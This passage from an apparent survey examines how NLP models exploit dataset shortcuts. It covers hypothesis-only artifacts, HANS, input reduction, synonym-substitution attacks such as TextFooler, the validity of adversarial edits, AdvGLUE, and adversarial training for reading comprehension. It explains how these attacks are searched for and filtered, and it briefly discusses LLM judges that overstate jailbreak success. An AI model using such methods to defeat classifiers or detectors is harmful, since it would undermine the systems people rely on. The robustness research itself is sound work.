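$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The bottom is what that share would be if the word and the label were unrelated. Take an invented set of 30,000 hypotheses, with 10,000 for each label. "Nobody" appears in 300 of them, and 270 of those are contradictions. With natural logarithms,

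$$\mathrm{PMI} = \ln \frac{270/30{,}000}{(300/30{,}000) \times (1/3)} = \ln 2.7 \approx 0.99$$

A word unrelated to the label would score 0, and a word found only in contradictions would score ln 3, or about 1.10. A word that occurs just five times, always in contradictions, would outrank "nobody". To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to every count before scoring. "Nobody" then has 370 of its 600 counts under contradiction and scores about 0.62, while the rare word has 105 of 305 and scores about 0.03.

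Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so no single word explains the 67% accuracy. Length is a clue too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Deleting the items that contain these clues would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in entailments and neutral items, so it would become a clue for those labels.

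### Does a shortcut in the data mean that models use it?

To test whether models trained on both sentences ignored these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText had labeled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three such models. ESIM scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy items and 71.3% on its hard ones. On matched MultiNLI items, it scored 86.2% on the easy ones and 59.3% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

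The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Items without a telltale word may be harder for other reasons, perhaps because the worker wrote them more carefully. The hard items are by definition those that fastText gets wrong, so a model that scores 71% on them must be using the premise. *AmericasNLI* (2021), which tests NLI in languages with very little training text, supports this. Hypothesis-only models mostly beat chance, but nearly all models did better when they also had the premise.

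Another approach is to train a model normally and remove the premise at test time. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT and two similar pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored between 35.2% and 35.5% on matched MultiNLI items without premises, about the same as always giving the most common label. One older recurrent network scored 45.2%. The pretrained models may not use the clues in the hypothesis, or they may have given the same label to every input without a premise because they were trained only on complete pairs. A model that doesn't react to "nobody" when the premise is missing could still react to it when there is one.

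Universal triggers are a more direct test because they add a clue to a complete pair. The trigger search found the same words that the artifact explanation predicts. In Verma and Agarwal's count, 96% of the SNLI hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, and all of those with "joyously" are neutral. For the random words they list, the most common label accounts for 38% to 62% of hypotheses. Some of the added words may change the right answer, but the damage is too large and too closely related to the word counts for that to explain all of it. Models do use these clues, along with other information.

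### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. For the first, they made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance, because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model given both sentences can read the label from the premise.

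A premise-only model would expose that trick. So in the second dataset they put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

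Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. The two sentences together determine it, so a model can label every item correctly without understanding English.

SNLI seems to have milder versions of this. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the items it had missed with the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The word "camera" was enough for the classifier to answer "contradiction", presumably because people in SNLI's photos tend to smile at cameras.

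Feng and colleagues say that the extra noun looks useless to people. That is true of "camera", but less so of "train" in their other example, where the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". Some of the 15% may be reasonable guesses from partial evidence.

### When every word of the hypothesis is in the premise

Word overlap is another shortcut that requires both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that NLI models use three rules of thumb based on it. For *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set on which those rules often fail.

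| Rule | What a model using it accepts as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

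Training on MultiNLI rarely penalizes a model for following these rules. The training set has 2,158 items where the lexical-overlap rule gives the right label and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by adding a rule about negation and still use the lexical-overlap rule for everything else.

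McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't judge a pair by how plausible its hypothesis is. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction the test needs. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%.

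| BERT's accuracy (%) | Pairs where the rule works | Pairs where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. ESIM and Decomposable Attention never exceeded 3% on examples where a rule gives the wrong answer. BERT did not always follow the rules. About half the time, it correctly predicted that "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't entail "The doctor resigned". But it never predicted that the same sentence doesn't entail "The lawyer danced", and it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

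HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too, but crowdworkers, unlike the models, did about equally well on entailments (75% correct) and non-entailments (77%). They scored no higher than this even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 of 200 workers for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The failures could have come from the networks or from the data. BERT had done well on a grammar test that requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, to the training data. BERT and ESIM rose to 100% on HANS. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the rule fails, because it ignores word order.

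For most of these networks, then, the data was the main obstacle. But the extra training also created new shortcuts. When the added examples included passive sentences with only one of the two labels, BERT got 0% of the passives with the other label right, apparently because it had learned to answer by sentence type.

### Questions reduced to one word

Models can also keep an answer after losing almost all the words that support it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which estimates how much each word contributes to the model's confidence, removes the least important word, and repeats this while the answer stays the same. TextFooler ranks words in a similar way but attacks the most important ones.

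In one SQuAD paragraph, Tesla spends money from John Jacob Astor on his Colorado Springs experiments. DrQA answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence. On average, input reduction shortened SQuAD questions to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5.

Unlike the models, people did poorly on the reduced inputs. Their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6% with full questions to 31.7% with reduced ones. On SNLI, they correctly labeled 27.7% of entailments, 52.7% of neutral items and 60.6% of contradictions. These average 47%, above the 33% expected by chance, so some of the reduced hypotheses still contained a usable clue.

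Feng and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the training objective rather than to artifacts. Standard training raises the probability of the right answer on every example, and all of those examples are sensible questions with answers. Nothing teaches the model to be unsure. They therefore continued training with an objective that also rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs:

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

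Here *f* gives the model's probabilities, *x̃* is a reduced input, *λ* sets the weight of the second term, and the entropy *H* is highest when the model assigns every answer the same probability. After this training, SQuAD questions could be shortened only to 5.0 words on average before the answer changed. F1 on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. The question about Tesla could now be shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

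So the model could use more of the question without losing accuracy, but ordinary training had not made it do so. The original behavior is less clearly a failure of comprehension. The question "did" has no right answer, and a model that must choose some span might as well choose the most likely one.

### Changed questions that keep their answer

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, avoided this objection by looking for complete questions. They attacked a BERT model trained on SQuAD2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes over 43,000 questions with no answer in the paragraph. The model could therefore reply that a question had no answer. It correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with 99% confidence when the question named Robert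 Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline.

Their program replaces words in a question and queries the model, keeping the five most promising versions at each step. An attack succeeds only if the model gives its old answer *ŷ* a higher probability for the new question *x′* than for the original *x*:

$$P(\hat y \mid x') > P(\hat y \mid x)$$

Replacing words with others of the same part of speech fooled the model on up to 95% of the questions, but when Welbl and colleagues read 100 of these altered questions, only 51 were well formed and called for a different response. Replacing names with others of the same type fooled the model on 54.7% of the questions, and 84 of the 100 they read were valid by the same standard. If that share holds throughout, valid name replacements fooled the model on about 46% of the questions.

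Training on unanswerable questions had evidently helped. With a smaller search, the name attack fooled the SQuAD2.0 model on 34% of questions and a model trained on the original SQuAD on 70%. This supports Jia's suspicion that models can skip checking whether the text justifies their answer because every question in SQuAD has one. Welbl and colleagues caution that the 70% is hard to interpret, because a model trained without unanswerable questions has no defined way to respond to one.

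As a defense, they added questions with randomly replaced names to the training data and labeled them "no answer". The attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and overall F1 stayed at 76.5%. However, F1 fell from 77.1% to 72.2% on answerable questions and rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on unanswerable ones, so the model had also become more likely to predict "no answer". Its F1 against Jia and Liang's AddSent distractors also rose, from 66.0% to 70.3%.

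The largest gain, 10.9 points of F1, came from an experiment with deliberately biased training data. Each training paragraph contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "How many" question, so a model could do well in training by finding the number and ignoring the rest of the question. The test paragraphs contained several possible answers of the right type.

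| F1 (%) | Questions about people | Dates | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | 63.1 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| Biased data plus altered questions | 66.6 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Training and test data mixed together | 78.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

The 10.9 points apply only to number questions in this setup. Even with the defense, the model stayed well below its score on mixed data, partly because the mixed test set also includes the easy paragraphs.

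### Which explanation fits which attack?

A model that lacks word knowledge would fail on items that depend on a fact it never learned. This fits the failures on replaced countries and planets in Glockner's test set. It can't explain the failures on HANS, where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and BERT fails to account for word order.

If models fail because they learned artifacts and other patterns in the data, we can predict which wrong answer they will give. "Nobody" should push a model towards "contradiction", high overlap between premise and hypothesis should push it towards "entailment", and a question answering model should take its answer from a sentence that closely resembles the question. Models make all three errors. If they fail because the training objective is weak, we can predict only that a model will keep its answer when the question loses or changes words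 that training never forced it to use. The results of input reduction and the attack by Welbl and colleagues fit this prediction.

When a synonym search such as TextFooler changes a model's prediction, the change alone doesn't reveal the cause. If a model stops predicting entailment when "There are animals outdoors" becomes "There are beasts outdoors", it may have learned too little about the word "beasts", or it may have relied on "animals", which is itself a clue for entailment in SNLI.

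The effects of the data and the objective are the hardest to separate, because the objective only rewards what works on the data. Most of the repairs changed both. Welbl and colleagues added new questions to the training data and a new term to the objective, and Feng and colleagues did the same with reduced inputs. The HANS experiment separates the two better because it changed only the data. With the ordinary objective, BERT reached 100% accuracy once the training set contained many counterexamples, at least when they had the same form as the test items.

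Word knowledge is also hard to distinguish from patterns in the training data. ESIM did well on word pairs from its training data, but it may have learned facts about those words or only which label usually goes with each pair. Decomposable Attention's trouble with antonyms in a new order suggests that the models learned the labels. Welbl and colleagues found place names especially easy to exploit and, like Glockner and colleagues, suspect that similar embeddings are the reason. But a model that could answer its training questions without using the place name would make the same mistakes.

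## Do the edited examples keep their correct answers?

Programs such as TextFooler count an edit as a success whenever it changes the model's answer, but the new answer is a mistake only if the original answer is still correct for the edited text. The programs' similarity filters are meant to ensure this. Researchers had people, and later GPT-4, check the edited examples and found that many edits had changed the correct answer.

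### Near neighbors that change the label

In ordinary embeddings, antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" lie close together, as do members of the same category, such as "Singapore" and "Malaysia". The embeddings used by TextFooler and the genetic attack are adjusted to push antonyms apart, and the adjustment works. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found no antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbors of the words that TextFooler replaced.

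It does much less about members of the same category. In one news story that Chiang and Lee reproduce, TextFooler replaced "Singapore" with "Malaysia", and in another it turned a prize of 10 million dollars into one of 10 billion. The attacked model only had to name the topic of each story, and a story about painkillers has the same topic in either country. In NLI, the same swap can decide the label. Take the invented premise "A tourist is taking photos in Singapore" and two edits to one hypothesis:

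| | Valid edit | Invalid edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | A tourist is in Singapore. | A tourist is in Singapore. |
| Edited hypothesis | A traveler is in Singapore. | A tourist is in Malaysia. |
| Right answer before | entailment | entailment |
| Right answer after | entailment | contradiction |

If an invalid edit changes the correct answer to "contradiction", a model that gives that answer is right, but its answer still counts as a failure in the attack success rate. If a model's answers rarely change when words are replaced with real synonyms, most of the replacements that do change its answers will be ones that should change them.

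Invalid edits also occur in sentiment classification, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive, which is a reasonable reading of the new sentence. A stricter attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT again switched to positive, but this time it was clearly wrong, because the edited review is still negative.

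### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee began with PWWS, which can change a sentence's meaning even though it takes its replacements from WordNet and so should be the attack most likely to use synonyms. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses. "Recommend" can mean to praise something or to push for it, so PWWS may replace it with "urge" in a review that says "I highly recommend it". In news stories, "world" became "cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist analyzing a man's blood.

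Across 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier, PWWS replaced 26,600 words. Software determined which sense each original word had in its sentence. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and about 4% were other forms of the same word.

For attacks that don't use WordNet, the table shows the average makeup of the 30 candidates per word that the attacker can choose from.

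| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee consider the last column mostly unusable. That is probably true of their examples, but they didn't have anyone rate these words, and requiring a WordNet synonym is a narrow standard for NLI. Replacing "dogs" with "animals" in an entailed hypothesis usually keeps the label, even though "animals" would fall in the last column because it is a broader term. The table also describes the candidates before the attack's filters remove any.

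Those filters don't help much, though. Chiang and Lee tested how well embedding similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and they put guessing at 0.5. It scored 0.98 when the other words were antonyms, but only 0.63 when they were synonyms in the wrong sense. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after they replaced ten words with random common ones, the average similarity was roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower.

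### Success rates under stricter limits

If loose filters let bad edits through, tighter ones should reduce the success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured by how much in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They distinguish four conditions an attacker may want an edit to meet: it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, changes few characters, and doesn't make a reader suspicious.

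Morris and colleagues checked the output of TextFooler and the genetic attack on three sets of reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and had ten online workers rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require. A grammar checker also found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

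Alzantot and colleagues had reported a much better result for the genetic attack. Their readers still classified the edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The results may differ partly because the studies asked readers different questions. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Readers can also correctly identify a review's sentiment after its details have changed.

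Next they tightened TextFooler. They had workers rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and set each limit where the workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5, their figure for the original attack, to 0.9, and the minimum between sentences to 0.98. They also rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error.

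| TextFooler's success rate against BERT (%) | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

For the edits that passed, average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Workers who had to tell these edited sentences from real ones were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

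Most of the fall in success rate comes from the limit on word similarity. Removing it raised the rate on SNLI back to 69.8%, while removing the sentence limit raised it to 31.2% and removing the grammar check to 9.0%. Few words have any neighbor with a similarity above 0.9, so the word limit must exclude many good replacements along with the bad ones. The 7.2% therefore means that an attacker restricted to very close neighbors seldom finds one that works, not that BERT withstands valid synonyms on 93% of SNLI items. Morris and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to rate the SNLI and MultiNLI edits, so the limits there come from judgments about reviews and general word pairs.

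The grammar check also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news items, the same checker found only 0.97 errors per item. They also noticed that the stricter attack often changes only a word's ending, because other forms of a word are its closest neighbors. Such edits usually keep the label, but they test how a model handles bad grammar more than whether it recognizes synonyms.

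Morris and colleagues also compared the two search methods on Rotten Tomatoes sentences under the same limits on edits. Under TextFooler's original limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of items and the greedy search on 91.1%. Under the stricter limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser limits.

### What readers notice

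Papers that introduce an attack usually include small-scale human ratings. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that TextFooler's human evaluation had two participants and BERT-Attack's had three. They surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 original and edited reviews, using nine word-replacement attacks to make the edits. Each participant first labeled a mix of original and edited reviews as positive or negative and said whether a computer had altered each one.

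Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the edited ones. Because they also disagreed with the expected label on 11% of the originals, the edits account for about 17 points of the 28% disagreement on the edited texts.

| Attack | Edited reviews given the expected label (%) |
|---|---|
| BAE and CLARE | 55.4 each |
| PSO | 63.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 |
| PWWS | 74.8 |
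| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 |
| IGA | 87.5 |

Like BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their replacement words from a language model, which may suggest "terrible" in place of "wonderful". People did little better than guessing on texts edited by BAE and CLARE, but their results on TextFooler's edits did not differ significantly from their results on the original texts.

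The raters who mostly got the sentiment right gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so their results probably don't contradict those of Morris and colleagues, whose raters were unsure whether it preserved meaning. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly favorable, but an NLI label often depends on a single detail, so the 85.9% probably overstates how well TextFooler's edits preserve NLI labels.

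People suspected that a computer was involved in producing 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified about half of the changed words. Texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious, but they were no more likely to get the wrong label. Limiting the number of changed words therefore makes an attack harder to notice without making it more valid.

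The survey covered only English reviews of up to 50 words, and it weighted small and large edits equally, which real attacks might not. Its general finding agrees with an earlier comparison based on automatic measures and human judgment. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fooled the classifiers, but they often made the text unnatural and often changed its correct label.

### A benchmark built from the survivors

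Another way to deal with invalid examples is to have people remove them and keep the rest as a fixed test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. Three of the tasks involve inference: MultiNLI, a smaller set called RTE, and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The other two are sentiment classification and spotting duplicate questions. The benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on fourteen methods:

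| Type | Methods |
|---|---|
| Changed words | TextBugger (typos), TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO (replacements from a database of word meanings), CompAttack (a white-box mixture of these) |
| Changed or added sentences | SCPN and T3 (altered sentence structure), AdvFever (rewriting rules that preserve entailment), tautologies from Naik and colleagues' stress tests, random web addresses and user names |
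| Examples designed by people | templates about time and negation from the testing method CheckList, number items from the stress tests, ANLI (inference items that people wrote to fool a model), Jia and Liang's distractors |

The automatic attacks altered items from GLUE's development sets to fool BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models. A program then kept only the examples that also fooled the other two targets, and discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. For sentence-level attacks, it kept the examples most similar to the originals according to an automatic measure.

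Five crowdworkers labeled each remaining example, after passing a training round with at least 85% correct. An example stayed in if at least four of the five agreed and their label was the original one. On MultiNLI, few of the successful attacks got that far:

| Attack on MultiNLI | Success rate before filtering (%) | After filtering (%) | Successful examples discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 61.5 | 1.6 | 97.6 |
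| BERT-Attack | 65.0 | 2.6 | 96.1 |
| SememePSO | 78.5 | 3.5 | 95.6 |
| SCPN | 87.7 | 6.8 | 92.3 |
| TextBugger | 69.4 | 8.9 | 87.1 |
| Average of all eight filtered attacks | 65.5 | 3.8 | 93.4 |

Typos did best at preserving the correct answer, probably because people can read "hu ge" as "huge" without having to decide whether a new word means the same thing as the original.

According to the abstract, around 90% of the examples either change the meaning or also mislead human annotators. The paper's breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words, but neither of these flaws makes an example invalid. Of the examples that annotators saw, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators didn't agree enough on a label, and 20% to 30% failed because the majority chose a different label.

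At the midpoints of these ranges, 70 of every 100 successful examples are filtered out before anyone reads them. Of the other 30, ten or eleven fail for lack of agreement, seven or eight have a new label, and about twelve survive. People therefore rejected about 60% of the examples they read. That is still a lot, but the share may not apply to the attacks in general. Examples that fool three models may be invalid more often than others, since all three might correctly predict the new label when an edit really changes it. Some unaltered items would also have failed the agreement test, since people often disagree about ordinary NLI pairs.

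Wang and colleagues did not filter the tautologies, the random web addresses or the human-designed examples, reasoning that they were valid by construction or that people had already checked them. This assumption is slightly too strong for the tautologies, since Naik and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed with the expected label.

The hidden test set has 4,978 items, 1,864 of them from MultiNLI. All the models below trained on the ordinary GLUE data.

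| Large version of each model, score (%) | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE, MultiNLI matched | AdvGLUE, MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 39.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 39.0 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 52.5 |

Four models with special training for robustness averaged between 30.3% and 53.7%, so none reached the level of ordinary T5.

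These scores are better evidence of real errors than unfiltered success rates, since most of the labels have passed a human check. But they don't measure how often a model fails on edited text, because AdvGLUE keeps the automatically generated examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa and drops the ones they got right. This lowers the scores of similar models, including the BERT and RoBERTa in the table, which are separately trained copies. The errors also carry over strongly to ELECTRA, which wasn't used in the selection but scores 14.6%, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

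The benchmark also lacks a proper human score. Wang and colleagues report 89% on the filtered MultiNLI examples, but they calculated this by comparing one annotator's answer with the majority's. The filter kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so that comparison can hardly give less than 80%.

### A success rate that requires a surviving label

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, propose to change the measure instead of the test set. They count an attack as successful only if the model errs, the right label has survived, and a program that looks for edited text has failed to notice the edit:

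$$\text{corrected success rate} = \frac{\text{items with a wrong answer, a surviving label and an undetected edit}}{\text{items right before the attack}}$$

A detector that flagged everything would reduce this rate to zero, so they also report how often their detector flags unaltered text. It flagged 6.6% of unaltered MultiNLI items and 0.8% of unaltered news stories.

They ran five attacks on 19 models and calculated corrected success rates from 100 MultiNLI items and 100 news stories. After correction, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MultiNLI. The smallest drop on MultiNLI was 51.5 points, for DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Its rate fell by 20.3 points on news stories.

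The fall to 6% has two causes, one of which is that some edits changed the correct label. For three of the five attacks, an average of about 40% of edits on MultiNLI did this. BAE's share was higher and DeepWordBug's was lower, so TextFooler must be one of the three. If 40% also holds for GPT-2 XL, the changed labels reduce its 94.9% to roughly 55%.

The detector must account for most of the remaining drop, from about 55% to 6%, but it had an advantage because Gupta and colleagues trained it to tell original training items from TextFooler's versions of them. It also worked fairly well on other attacks, catching 40% to 84% of their valid edits on MultiNLI, though BAE mostly evaded it. But the attacks ran without access to the detector, and an attacker who could query it might search for edits that fool both the detector and the model. The 6% therefore describes a detector trained on the attack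 it faces, against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The 55% is more relevant for judging whether GPT-2 XL understands the sentences.

That figure depends on GPT-4, which decided whether each label had changed and which, by the estimate in the paper, is wrong 10% to 20% of the time. If GPT-4 errs at a rate *e* in both directions and the true share of changed labels is *r*, the observed share is

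$$r(1-e) + (1-r)e$$

An observed 40% then implies a true share of 37.5% if *e* is 10% and 33.3% if it is 20%. But the errors may not balance. GPT-4 is also a language model, so a clumsy word that confuses the attacked model could confuse GPT-4 too. GPT-4 would then mark the label as changed where the attacked model had made a real mistake. If all of GPT-4's errors were of this kind, the true share could be as low as 20%.

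The comparison between tasks is more reliable because the same judge assessed both. The attacks changed 11% to 32% of the labels on news stories, a smaller share than most of them changed on MultiNLI. This fits the idea that inference labels are easier to change by accident than topic labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives further reason to check such judges against people. It compared language-model judges with human labels in safety tests, where the judge decides whether an attack has made a chatbot produce harmful content. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they made attacks look more successful than they were. The paper attributes this to the unusual text that attacks produce, differences between the attacked models and the complexity of the behavior being judged. Deciding an NLI label is a different and probably easier task, so these figures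 don't carry over to GPT-4's verdicts on MultiNLI, but one of the paper's remedies does. It multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of reported successes that people confirm. If a judge reports an 80% success rate and people confirm three quarters of a sample of those successes, the corrected estimate is 60%.

### When does validity matter?

One objection to all these audits is that a hostile user doesn't care about good prose. Morris and colleagues accept this for some attacks. People who download an illegally shared document know that someone altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. But someone trying to get a plagiarized paper past a checker needs correct grammar.

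The reply answers the demand that edited text look natural, but it is much weaker against the demand that the text keep its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news has to get past a detector and still mislead its readers. If the edits have turned it into harmless nonsense, letting it through does no damage. In a security test, the edited text must therefore still do what the attacker wants. Whether it must also look natural depends on who reads it, and the test should include a detector like the one Gupta and colleagues built only if the real system would have one.

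A comprehension test needs correct labels, because wrong ones penalize models that understand the sentences. Natural wording matters less, but if people also struggle to understand a sentence, a model's error on it is little evidence of what the model lacks.

Researchers also use edited examples as training data. Zhang and colleagues consider obvious spelling and grammar errors acceptable only in training data, where the aim is to make the model robust to them. Wrong labels do more harm in training than badly written sentences. A model trained on "A tourist is in Malaysia", labeled as an entailment of a premise about Singapore, learns to ignore the difference between the two countries, which is the mistake that Glockner and colleagues' test exposed.

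## Can models be made resistant to these edits?

Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy of training on altered examples. Running all of AddSent on SQuAD's training set would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences that their program generates before crowdworkers correct them. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the ordinary examples plus copies with such a sentence added to the end of the paragraph. They trained a second model on the ordinary examples alone.

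| BiDAF's F1 (%) | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent-style sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model seems almost immune to AddSent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang made two changes to the attack (last row). They put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and they used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". Neither change makes the distractor more relevant to the question. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. These rules work on every distractor in its training data without requiring the model to compare the sentence with the question.

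### Varying the distractor

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal tried to remove both shortcuts from the training data. Their version of the attack, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It picks the fake answer at random from answers of the same type in SQuAD's training set, so that a model can't learn to recognize the distractor by a particular name. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples were altered.

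| F1 (%) | Ordinary training | Training on AddSent | Training on AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Distractor at the end | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

In the middle column, moving the distractor to the start lowers the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowers it by another 5.1, so the model relies mostly on position. The model trained on AddSentDiverse does about equally well on all four attacks. It scores slightly lower than the AddSent-trained model when the distractor is at the end, presumably because it can't use the distractor's position as a shortcut.

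When the distractor was always the first sentence in training, the model learned that position, scoring 79.8% on distractors at the start of a paragraph and 60.2% on those at the end. Always inserting the distractor as the third sentence worked much better, with scores of 72.8% at the start and 75.5% at the end. SQuAD paragraphs vary in length, so the third sentence may be the last in one paragraph and near the middle in another.

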